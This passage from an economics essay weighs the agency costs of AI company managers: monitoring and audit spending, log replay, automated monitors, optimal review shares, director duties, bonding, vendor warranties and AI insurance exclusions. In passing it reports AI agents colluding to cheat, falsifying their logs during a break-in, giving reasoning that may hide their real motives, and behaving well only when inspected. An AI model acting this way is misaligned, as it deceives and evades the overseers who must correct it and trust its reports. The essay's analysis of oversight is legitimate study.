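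There is evidence for both effects of ability. Some of the loss from earlier systems came from incompetence. Hadfield and Koh cite tests published by Raman and colleagues in 2025, in which almost all the language models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Newer models in Anthropic's shop set more sensible prices than their predecessor, although better tools and instructions also helped. METR judged that the cooperating agents at OpenAI had reached milestones in their cheating that an agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even over a long run. A board that upgraded its AI manager could therefore see fewer bad orders every month while the system became better at hiding the ones that remained.

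## Monitoring AI managers

A board that puts an AI system in charge of a company still has to watch what the system does and restrict what it may do. Jensen and Meckling count both as monitoring. Testing a system before it takes the job is a separate cost and is not counted here. Software leaves better records than people do, and a board can have it checked around the clock. But it acts faster than people can follow, and the prospect of being caught may not deter it. Monitoring could therefore cost much less than it does for a human manager, or much more.

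### What companies spend on monitoring executives

Auditors' fees are the clearest measure of what companies spend on monitoring. FEI Daily, a news site for finance executives, puts the median fee among the large US companies in the S&P 500 at $7.96 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The mean was higher, at $12.2 million, because the top quarter of companies paid 58.5 percent of the total. Companies with revenue above $5 billion paid 0.057 percent of it to their auditors, about half the share paid by companies with revenue between $1 billion and $5 billion. The 6,674 companies that reported fees to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for 2025 paid $18.7 billion in total, or an average of about $2.8 million each, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026).

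Companies also pay to check their own procedures. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal controls keep its accounts reliable, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Smaller companies are exempt from the second requirement. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. The sample was small and does not represent all companies. The chief executive of Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments, told a House panel that losing the exemption had roughly doubled the auditor's fees, according to Thomson Reuters. He also put the cost of outside control staff at about half a million dollars a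 year, though he had an obvious reason to stress the burden.

The rest of the spending on controls is hard to measure, because companies use the same staff and software for other purposes. A 2013 survey that GAO drew on suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies subject to attestation spent on section 404. If that still holds, internal costs are slightly larger than auditors' fees.

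Monitoring costs also include the board's pay. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025) reports that the average S&P 500 director received $336,352 in the 2025 proxy year, so a board of ten would cost about $3.4 million. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* reports a median of $257,000 in the Russell 3000, an index that includes many smaller companies.

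A typical S&P 500 company might therefore spend about $11 million a year on its auditor and directors, plus the cost of its internal controls. Only part of this pays for supervising the top executives, since auditors examine the whole company's accounts and directors also give advice. The figure also excludes executive pay schemes, which count as monitoring too. If a chief executive's wealth rises and falls with the share price, the board can leave many decisions to her without reviewing each one. An AI manager needs no share options, which saves money, but the board loses an incentive that reduces the need to review decisions.

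### Records, replay and automated checks

An AI manager works through software, so a company can record every instruction it receives, every document it reads and every payment it makes. A human executive leaves emails and minutes, but much of what influenced her happened in conversation or in her head. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend recording the source data, the agent's inferences and decision, the action and its effects, and each handoff of work between agents. In their example of the forty overpriced orders, the blame falls partly on the vendor's web page, the model that followed its instructions, and the company that let the agent order unsupervised for a month, and nobody could apportion it without a record.

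Such a record helps only if the manager cannot falsify it. Some of the agents in the July break-in falsified theirs. A bank's list of payments and a mail server's copy of each message do not depend on the manager's honesty. A board could build its log from sources like these and check the manager's own summary against them.

The company can also rerun an AI manager's decision with one input changed. Suppose the AI manager has chosen an expensive supplier, and the board suspects that a hidden instruction on the supplier's website influenced the choice. Language models give somewhat random answers, so one rerun would prove little. But if the system chose that supplier in 95 of 100 reruns with the page and in only 20 of 100 without it, the page influenced the choice. The board could also swap the names of two suppliers to test for favouritism. It could not rerun a human executive's decision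 this way, because she would remember her first decision and guess what the board was testing.

The ability to rerun an AI manager's decisions follows from how software works, but its value to boards is unproven. A faithful replay requires the same version of the model, the same memory and the same answers from every outside system that the manager consulted. A replay of a negotiation has to stop at the first changed offer, because nobody knows how the other side would have replied. Finding the cause of a decision can also take many runs. Removing each of 20 documents in turn and running the decision 100 times for each would take 2,000. Even then, if either of two documents was enough to produce the decision, removing only one would change nothing, and the board could miss that the two together fully explain it.

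Other AI systems can check the manager continuously and pass only suspicious actions to people. Suppose a manager takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitoring system flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The system would flag 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. People would then review about 109 actions instead of 10,000, which could greatly reduce the cost of supervision. However, reviewers would see about eleven false alarms for every real one, and they may start approving everything.

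### Where the usual remedies fail

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the three conventional ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and punishment) fit AI agents poorly. Incentives work on motivation, but an AI agent often fails because it lacks competence at an unfamiliar task. Developers could make a system want money for itself so that a bonus would motivate it, but this would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was supposed to cure. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a system that does not value money, freedom or reputation. A company can still dismiss the system, although this may be expensive if the company depends on it.

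Monitoring is more expensive when punishment does not deter the manager. A board can control a person by checking only a few of her actions, because she does not know which ones it will check. Suppose a false expense claim would bring an executive $100,000, and getting caught would cost her $2 million in lost pay and reputation. If she cares only about the average outcome, any chance of detection above 5 percent would deter her. An AI manager that ignores penalties would not be deterred, so checking 5 percent of its actions would find only about 5 percent of its mistakes, if those mistakes are unrelated to one another.

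Spot checks work better against repeated mistakes. If the system makes the same bad order forty times and the company checks each order with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. Catching one is enough to correct the cause. AI systems may also respond somewhat to inspection, since the models that Biancotti and colleagues tested responded to descriptions of regulation. But a manager that responds to inspection might behave well only when it expects to be inspected.

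Monitoring any agent has limits. Kolt points out that principals often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work, which also makes it hard for them to judge the result. It may be impossible to tell at the time whether an investment was sensible. The speed, scale and unexpected behaviour of AI agents make monitoring harder. Kolt gives running an online shop as an example of work that is hard to evaluate. He also quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people supervise systems designed to outperform them.

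Monitoring an AI manager is easier when checking a decision is easier than making it. A director who could not have found the cheapest of 500 suppliers can still compare the chosen price with a few quotes. Monitoring is hardest for decisions such as an acquisition, where a director could learn from a full log what the manager read but not whether it judged the business correctly. Kolt observes that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. This is true of observation, but a restriction such as a cap on payments prevents a large mistake whether or not anybody is watching.

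### Evidence from code review

Companies already supervise large amounts of AI work in software development, where one developer usually reviews another's proposed change, called a pull request, before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of accepted changes per engineer within twelve months. The company reached this target in the tenth month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's work before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed at the time.

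The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

The remaining human review also became less substantial. He and colleagues distinguish reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. The share of changes that received a written comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many changes as before. A board that looked only at the share of actions approved by a person would have missed much of this decline.

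He and colleagues find no sign of a sudden drop in quality on the available measures. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked at, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also relied on the company's own labels for AI-written work, which may favour safer changes.

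A change labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from its first human review to adoption than a comparable change by the same developer. The number of correction rounds was about the same, so extra rounds did not cause the delay. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds than code written by people.

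Public projects show some evidence of a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no trace of AI, but the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for much of it. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30 percent.

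AI reviewers also create work. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they checked whether an AI system's comments were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too many code changes to review, although interviews suggested that companies that already had this problem were more likely to adopt it.

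A board could read every proposal for an acquisition or a new factory, because there are only a few each year. The evidence from code review is more relevant to the thousands of prices, refunds, orders and messages that an AI manager might handle itself. A human executive would have relied on a staff for these, and the staff would have noticed each other's mistakes. Developers can also test code before adopting it and can usually reverse a bad change, which is harder with most business decisions.

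### Stated reasoning and shared blind spots

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Boards have never had such a record of a human chief executive's reasoning. The agents in the July break-in wrote that they knew the attack was unethical, which would have given a monitor ample warning. But the written reasoning may leave out the real reason for a decision, or justify a choice the model would have made anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI still monitored all of the model's tool use for outside customers, which took significant computing power.

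A board can still benefit from reading an AI manager's reasoning that is sometimes misleading, provided it investigates alarming passages and does not accept reassuring ones as proof. The reasoning is therefore useful for catching a careless manager, but much less useful for clearing a suspected one. For that, a company would have to return to external records and replays, which cost more.

Monitoring systems can also fail in the same places as the manager. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, both will miss an action only 1 percent of the time. If their failures are related, the chance that both miss is

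q² + ρq(1 − q),

where q is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5.5 percent, so the second monitor removes less than half of the first one's misses instead of nine tenths. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop, which shared a model with the shopkeeper, was a weak check for this reason. A monitor from a different developer might share fewer weaknesses, but developers train on much of the same text and often use similar methods.

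Kolt adds that automated supervision could encourage people to trust AI agents with more, so a failure in the monitors would do more damage. Darapaneni and colleagues compare the question of who monitors the monitor to corporate governance, where supervisors also need supervision. In a human company, the chain of supervision ends with shareholders, who lose money if it fails. Adding another AI monitor lengthens the chain but doesn't end it with someone who has something to lose, so such a person still has to check the last monitor.

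### How much to review

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how many actions a company should leave unreviewed. Let a be the share of actions that the manager takes without human review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when almost all the others are reviewed. Errors spread through other unreviewed actions, and β measures how strongly they do so. The expected cost per action is

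T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. That harm grows faster than a because each unreviewed mistake has more chances to cause others. With β = 1.5, an unreviewed action does 2.5 times as much harm when people review nothing as when they review nearly everything.

Differentiating gives

T′(a) = −c + h + 2βha,

which equals zero at

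a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

The second derivative, 2βh, is positive, so this is the point of lowest cost if it lies between 0 and 1. If h is greater than c, the formula gives a negative number and the company should review everything. If h is less than c/(1 + 2β), the formula gives a number above 1 and the company should review nothing. If errors do not spread, β is zero, and the company should review everything when an unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs, and nothing when it does less.

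The table shows the results for β = 1.5, with costs measured in multiples of c. Reviewing every action always costs 1.00.

| Harm relative to review cost (h/c) | Best unreviewed share (a*) | Cost at the best share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

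Darapaneni and colleagues describe the harm in their low-stakes case as a third of the cost of review, and give the best share, a*, as 0.78. But a ratio of exactly one third gives 0.67, and 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.3. The best share is therefore sensitive to small errors in estimating the harm.

The costs are less sensitive than the shares. At a ratio of 0.3, where the ideal is to review 22 percent of actions, a board that reviewed nothing would pay only about 3 percent more than the ideal, and one that reviewed everything would pay at most 37 percent more. At a ratio of 0.8, reviewing everything costs less than 1 percent more than the ideal, but reviewing nothing costs about 102 percent more. A board that cannot tell which case it is in would therefore do better to start with too much review than with too little.

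Cheaper reviews can also increase a company's spending on them. Suppose h is 0.3 and an AI assistant halves the cost of a review from 1 to 0.5. The best share of actions to review then rises from 22 to 78 percent. Spending on review rises from 0.22 to 0.39 per action, but the company gets much more protection for the money.

The model assumes that a review removes all the harm from an action, which silent approvals do not. If a review stops only a share d of the harm and errors do not spread, reviewing is worthwhile only when dh is greater than c. A reviewer who stops half the harm is therefore worth half as much as one who stops all of it. Capacity also limits review. If a manager takes 1,000 actions a day and the company's reviewers can handle 200, at least 80 percent will go unreviewed. With a ratio of 0.8, leaving that many unreviewed would cost 1.61 per action, compared with 0.99 at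 the best share. The company would then have to hire more reviewers, slow the manager down or accept the loss.

A single share for all actions would also be wasteful. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate one for each class of action, so a company might let its manager answer routine messages freely but review every loan. As a ceiling on the whole budget, they borrow a result that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb derived for information security in 2002: under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. The formula for monitoring in the numerical example, with unmonitored loss L₀ and effectiveness k, has a lower ceiling. The best spending as a share of the loss is

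M/L₀ = (√(kL₀) − 1)/(kL₀),

which reaches its maximum of 25 percent when kL₀ is 4. With L₀ = 10 and k = 1, the share is about 22 percent. Both ceilings depend on how quickly the returns to monitoring diminish, and neither allows for a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

Nobody has estimated the parameters of the review model. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that a company start by logging an agent's actions for a week and classifying each as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful. A week of logs would give a reasonable idea of a customer-service system's common mistakes, but it would reveal little about an AI executive's rare and expensive ones, which matter most to shareholders.

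### What the law leaves to people

Company law requires some human supervision regardless of its cost. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. The remaining directors may be other companies, but they cannot be AI systems, which are not legal persons. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has kept its AI board member as a pilot despite the regulator's objection.

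These rules apply to directors, so a human board could still delegate most of a chief executive's decisions to an AI system. At a US listed company, though, people would have to take responsibility for the accounts, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the principal executive and financial officers to certify the annual and quarterly reports. Anyone who certifies figures an AI manager produced needs a way to check that they are right. The small companies likely to try AI managers first face fewer demands, because many are private and the smaller listed ones are exempt from auditor attestation.

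Directors must also supervise what they delegate. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system to inform them about the company's compliance with the law. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore its reports. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the English High Court similarly held that directors who delegate a task keep a duty to supervise it.

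These duties do not specify how many of a manager's actions the board should review. Delaware plaintiffs have to show bad faith, which is difficult, so a board that has a working reporting system and regularly reads the reports would probably meet the minimum. An AI manager could still make the duty harder to meet. If its monitors raised a hundred alerts a day, almost all of them false, the company would have a permanent record of every warning that the directors might have acted on. It is uncertain how courts would treat a real warning buried among thousands of false ones.

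Directors are also responsible for deciding whether to use an AI manager. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that adopting AI falls within their responsibility for strategy, and that their duty to act in the company's best interests is broad enough to cover it, although courts rarely enforce that duty. Birchall cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. In that survey, 49 percent of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should remain with people.

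Other laws protect the people a decision affects. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore set a to zero for such decisions, whatever the cost of review. When h/c is 0.3, this raises the cost per action from 0.73 to 1.00, so compliance costs the company about a quarter of the price of a review per action. The model includes only harm to the company, so following it could mean not reviewing decisions that would cost shareholders little but greatly harm an employee or a customer.

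## Bonding when the manager owns nothing

A manager can spare shareholders some of the checking and restricting by bonding herself, which means paying for guarantees of her good conduct. Most of these guarantees put something of hers at risk. An AI manager has nothing to put at risk, so its guarantees have to come from someone else, such as the model's vendor, and shareholders will probably end up paying for them.

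### How human managers bond themselves

A chief executive can keep much of her wealth in the company's shares. If she owns 5 percent of the company, a project that wastes $10 million costs her $500,000. She can also agree to wait several years for part of her bonus and lose it if the profits behind it turn out to be false, or to pay back money she has already received. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses based on misstated accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong.

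A human manager's reputation is also at stake. A manager of fifty who expects to earn $3 million a year for another ten years could lose $30 million if a scandal ended her career. At fifty-nine she could lose only $3 million, so her reputation gives shareholders less assurance just as she has less reason to care about the company's future.

The bond against malfeasance that Jensen and Meckling mention works more like insurance. If the manager steals, the company that issued the bond repays the shareholders and then tries to recover the money from her.

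These devices depend on a manager who owns something and wants to keep it, and on shareholders who can take it away. A bankrupt manager has nothing to lose, a very rich one may not care about the loss, and shareholders may be unable to seize savings that a manager has moved abroad. When the conditions hold, a bond reduces the need for monitoring. In the earlier example of a $100,000 false expense claim, any chance of detection above 5 percent deterred an executive with $2 million to lose. If she had $200,000 to lose, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and if she had less than $100,000 to lose, even certain detection would not deter her.

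An agreed limit on the manager's powers can work even if she owns nothing. For example, the company's bank can refuse payments above $1 million without a second signature. Such a limit is also the easiest of these bonding devices to apply to software.

### Who pays for the guarantee

In the 1976 model, it makes no difference whether the manager or the shareholders pay for a guarantee. The founder in the earlier example sold half her company and took perquisites of 8, which left it worth 92. If an audit costing 0.5 would hold her perquisites to 5, the company would be worth 95 before paying for the audit.

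She ends up with 94.5 whoever pays the auditor. If she pays, buyers give her 47.5 for half the company, she keeps shares worth another 47.5, and the audit costs her 0.5. If the buyers pay, they take 0.5 off their offer, so she receives 47 in cash and keeps shares worth 47.5. If the company pays, each half is worth 47.25. Her wealth is 2.5 higher than without the audit, and the perquisites she gives up were worth only about 2.1 to her, if their value declines steadily as before, so she agrees to the audit.

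This result depends on several assumptions. The guarantee must restrain the founder equally well whoever provides it, and the contract must make clear who may check what. Buyers must compete for the shares and, on average, correctly forecast the guarantee's effect. The founder must also sell the shares herself, because the higher price is her reward for accepting the restriction. A hired executive with no shares to sell would have to recover the cost through her salary.

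An AI manager sells no shares and draws no salary, so it can neither pay for a guarantee nor profit from one. The company pays instead, directly or through the vendor's price. A promise that the system makes in its own name also binds nobody. The system is not a legal person, so no court would enforce the promise against it, and a month later the vendor may have replaced the version that made it.

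When shareholders know less than a human manager does, they can also learn something about her from her guarantee, because an honest manager gives up little by posting a bond, while a thief expects to lose it. They learn much less from an AI manager's offer to accept an audit, because the AI gives up nothing by making it.

### The judgment-proof manager

Lawyers call a person judgment proof if he cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people have too little reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because he cannot lose more than he has.

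Let x be what a person spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and ℓ the loss if one happens. The best level of care minimises

x + p(x)ℓ.

Now suppose that the person is liable for any accident he causes, cares only about the average outcome, and has assets y that are smaller than ℓ. He will minimise

x + p(x)y.

Suppose an accident would cause a loss of $100,000 and its probability is p(x) = 0.25/(1 + x), where x is spending on care in thousands of dollars. The best level of care costs $4,000 and reduces the chance of an accident from 25 to 5 percent. A person with $30,000 spends about $1,740, which reduces the chance to about 9 percent. A person with $4,000 or less spends nothing.

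Courts usually hold executives liable only if they were at fault. Shavell shows that this rule gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because someone who takes full care owes nothing. In the example, the person with $30,000 would now spend the full $4,000, because spending only $1,740 would leave him with an expected payment of about $2,740, for a total of about $4,480. Under the fault rule, anyone with at least $25,000, a quarter of the possible loss, takes full care. But a person with nothing takes no care under either rule.

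An AI manager owns nothing, so liability could not deter it even if it understood the law perfectly and disliked losing money. It might still be careful because its developers trained it to be, a possibility Shavell's model does not include.

Human executives are also judgment proof when the losses are large enough. A chief executive with $50 million who causes a loss of $5 billion can repay only 1 percent of it. Shareholders therefore already rely on other protections against the largest losses. When they appoint an AI manager, they give up more protection against losses that a human manager could repay, such as those from false expense claims or favours to friends.

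One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone who has assets and some control over the person causing the harm, as when employers answer for their employees. Companies may try to avoid this liability by blaming the software. Air Canada argued that its software was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the case and warns that companies will make such arguments more often as people attribute more independence to software. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that legal personhood for AI systems could leave injured people suing "assetless AI defendants".

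Holding the company liable protects customers and other outsiders, but the shareholders bear the cost. They can recover money only if somebody outside the company is also liable. Kolt considers making those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents liable, but notes that a higher standard of care for agents built for a specific field might lead large developers to avoid building them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources. A start-up selling an AI chief executive could then have almost no assets with which to compensate the shareholders.

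### Giving the manager something to lose

An obvious reply is to give the AI manager some assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage. The master's liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the fund's value. In a "digital peculium", the law could require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

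A fund of this kind could compensate outsiders, although a Roman-style limit would also reduce what they could claim from the company. The fund would do little for the shareholders if the company supplied the money. If the company puts $1 million in an account for its AI manager and takes some back after each bad decision, the shareholders recover only money that was already theirs, whereas a human manager who forfeits a bonus gives up money that would otherwise have been hers.

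Forfeiture could still help the shareholders if it made the AI manager more careful, which would require the system to treat the balance as worth keeping. Developers could perhaps train it to do so, but a system that values money also has a reason to take it and to hide mistakes that would lose it money. The board would then need more monitoring to guard against these effects of the bond.

The available experiments only hint at whether forfeiture would work. The models that Biancotti and colleagues tested responded to written descriptions of profit and risk, so a warning about forfeiture might influence an AI manager too. But Anthropic's shopkeeper sold goods at a loss despite a warning about bankruptcy. Neither experiment tested a system with assets of its own.

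It is also hard to use reputation as a bond for the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* observes that AI agents lack the "identity friction" that human accountability depends on. A disgraced executive cannot easily take on a new identity, but anyone with access to a program can start a fresh copy under a new name. The vendor does have a lasting reputation, and a public failure at one company could cost it sales to thousands of others. It therefore has more to lose than any single manager, provided that customers hear about the failure and can switch to another vendor.

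### Vendor warranties and indemnities

The vendor can also guarantee the system by contract. It might warrant that the system will meet a stated standard, or agree to pay the company for certain losses or legal claims (an indemnity). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that purchases of generative AI already include indemnities, and cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot products generate. That copyright commitment does not protect shareholders from an AI manager that overpays for an acquisition.

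There is a good economic argument for broader guarantees. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that users may be unable to find defects in an AI agent, or to fix the ones they find. If the vendor can prevent an accident more cheaply than the company using the agent, making the vendor liable gives it a reason to do so. However, vendors cannot foresee how customers will use their systems and may refuse to cover a risk they cannot measure. A vendor could also blame the company's instructions after a loss, so the two need to agree in advance who pays for what.

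Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If an AI manager costs $500,000 a year and the limit is one year's fees, the vendor would pay at most 2.5 percent of a $20 million loss. Its incentive to prevent that loss is then the same as if it had only $500,000 in assets. A rich vendor can therefore make itself judgment proof by contract. The vendor's bargaining power determines whether a board can insist on better terms.

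A generous warranty would give the board information as well as money. Suppose one vendor's system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and another's has a 5 percent chance. A full warranty costs the first vendor an average of $100,000 a year and the second $500,000. If customers will pay $300,000 extra for a warranty, only the vendor of the safer system profits from offering one. The shareholders pay the extra $300,000, but they learn which system is safer. This works only if the vendors know their own failure rates and can afford to pay. A warranty from a company such as Skyfall AI, which owns the businesses its system runs, would not benefit its shareholders, because they would be funding their own compensation.

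### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Insurance could pay for losses that neither the AI manager nor its vendor will cover. Older business policies often don't mention AI and may therefore cover some of the losses it causes. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that directors' and officers' insurance may cover claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities, and that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruptions involving AI.

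Insurers have begun to remove some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, when it arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work. The broadest applies to the main general liability policy and excludes all of these types of harm.

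According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An AI manager built on a language model would fit this definition. If such a manager cut a shop's cleaning budget and a customer slipped on the floor, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. If so, the broadest exclusion could apply to much of what the company does. Courts have not yet settled how broadly these exclusions apply.

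In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for three types of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes claims over the use of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and any breach of duty relating to AI. Directors who appointed an AI manager under such a policy could be uninsured against a claim that they supervised it badly. They would probably want higher pay or more protection from the company, and the shareholders would bear the cost of either.

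It is unclear how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that generative AI was a "very big topic" in an analysis of more than 40,000 insurance forms filed between 1 January and 21 April. But filing a form only allows an insurer to use it. Verisk's Joe Lam told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might instead cover AI for an extra premium.

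Some insurers already sell liability cover specifically for AI, and *Acting with AI* (2026) cites Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB as examples. The law firm Fenwick finds that exclusions are more common than new cover. It compares the change to cyber insurance, where insurers also began with exclusions and later sold separate policies. Liability insurance would still leave out much of the residual loss, because it pays for claims by other people. If an AI manager overpaid its suppliers, for example, the company would need a policy that covered its own losses.

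Such a policy would be hard to price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tries to connect an agent's recorded behaviour to the losses an insurer needs to estimate, and notes that cyber insurers already struggle with scarce data and with losses that strike many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year and, if the losses are independent, will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and their losses happen together, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion in one year out of a hundred.

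The price also depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In the earlier example, a customer who spends $4,000 on care has a 5 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, so full cover costs $5,000 before the insurer adds its expenses. If the law required full cover but insurers could not observe care, the customer in Shavell's model would spend nothing on it. The chance of a loss would return to 25 percent, and the premium would rise to $25,000. The records that a board uses to monitor its AI manager could therefore also lower premiums if the insurer can check them.

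Mandatory insurance mainly addresses harm to outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a mandate is necessary because judgment-proof parties have little reason to insure against losses they will never have to pay. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 that the person could not have paid anyway. Shareholders invested in hundreds of companies have little need to insure any one company against its own business mistakes, since they would pay the insurer's margin to remove a risk they have already spread. A small company with one owner would benefit more from this insurance.

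### Escrow and technical limits

A vendor could instead place money in escrow with an independent third party, who releases it to the company after an agreed kind of loss. The vendor then has its own money at stake and cannot escape payment by going bankrupt, although the two sides may still dispute who caused the loss. The vendor also gives up the higher return it could have earned elsewhere. If it puts $10 million in escrow at 4 percent when it could have earned 10 percent in its own business, it loses $600,000 a year, which it will try to recover by charging more. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of paying out the full amount, the expected payment is $100,000 a year.

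Insurance can be cheaper than an escrow fund because an insurer can back many policies with the same capital, as long as they do not all pay out together. Small vendors might be unable to afford an escrow fund. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that asset requirements can keep parties with few assets out of an activity, even when their participation would be worthwhile.

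Technical limits can prevent losses instead of compensating for them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) discusses electronic wallets that restrict what an AI agent can spend, and ways to verify what software has done. The legal principal remains a person or an institution, and the agent acts only within its mandate. Gong argues that the purpose is to let people safely delegate more actions, not to maximize the agent's autonomy.

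A spending limit makes the company miss some good opportunities, just as a contractual limit on a human manager does. A limit of $50,000 per order would prevent an AI manager from saving $20,000 by buying $200,000 of stock at a 10 percent discount. The limit also has to fit the likely mistakes. The purchasing agent that Darapaneni and colleagues describe placed forty overpriced orders without ever exceeding its limit of 50,000 rupees per order. If each was for the full amount, a monthly limit of 500,000 rupees would have stopped it after ten.

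The manager must also be unable to change the limit. After the July break-in, a board should not assume that an instruction or a setting the system can access will hold. A limit enforced by the company's bank is safer, because the manager would have to deceive or break into the bank to get around it.

Another commitment is to keep using the model version the board approved. The vendor can compute a digital fingerprint of that version, and secure hardware can later attest that the running model has the same fingerprint, so the board can detect an unannounced replacement. Attestation does not show that the approved model makes good decisions, and the vendor bears the cost of running an older version that it would have preferred to retire.

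### Where bonding ends and monitoring begins

Darapaneni and colleagues count constraints built into an AI agent as bonding. But under the 1976 definitions, a spending cap is monitoring if the principal imposes it and bonding if the manager offers it by contract. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids the choice by treating the two together as records, explanations and constraints.

A workable test is to count an expense as bonding if the manager or the vendor makes a commitment to the shareholders and is the first to pay for it, and as monitoring if the board imposes a restriction and the company is the first to pay. The test has to use the first payer because the cost may later pass to someone else through a price, as the 1976 result shows.

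| Arrangement | Who gives the guarantee | Who pays first | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap set by the board | Nobody | Company | Monitoring |
| Spending cap that the vendor guarantees will hold | Vendor | Vendor | Bonding |
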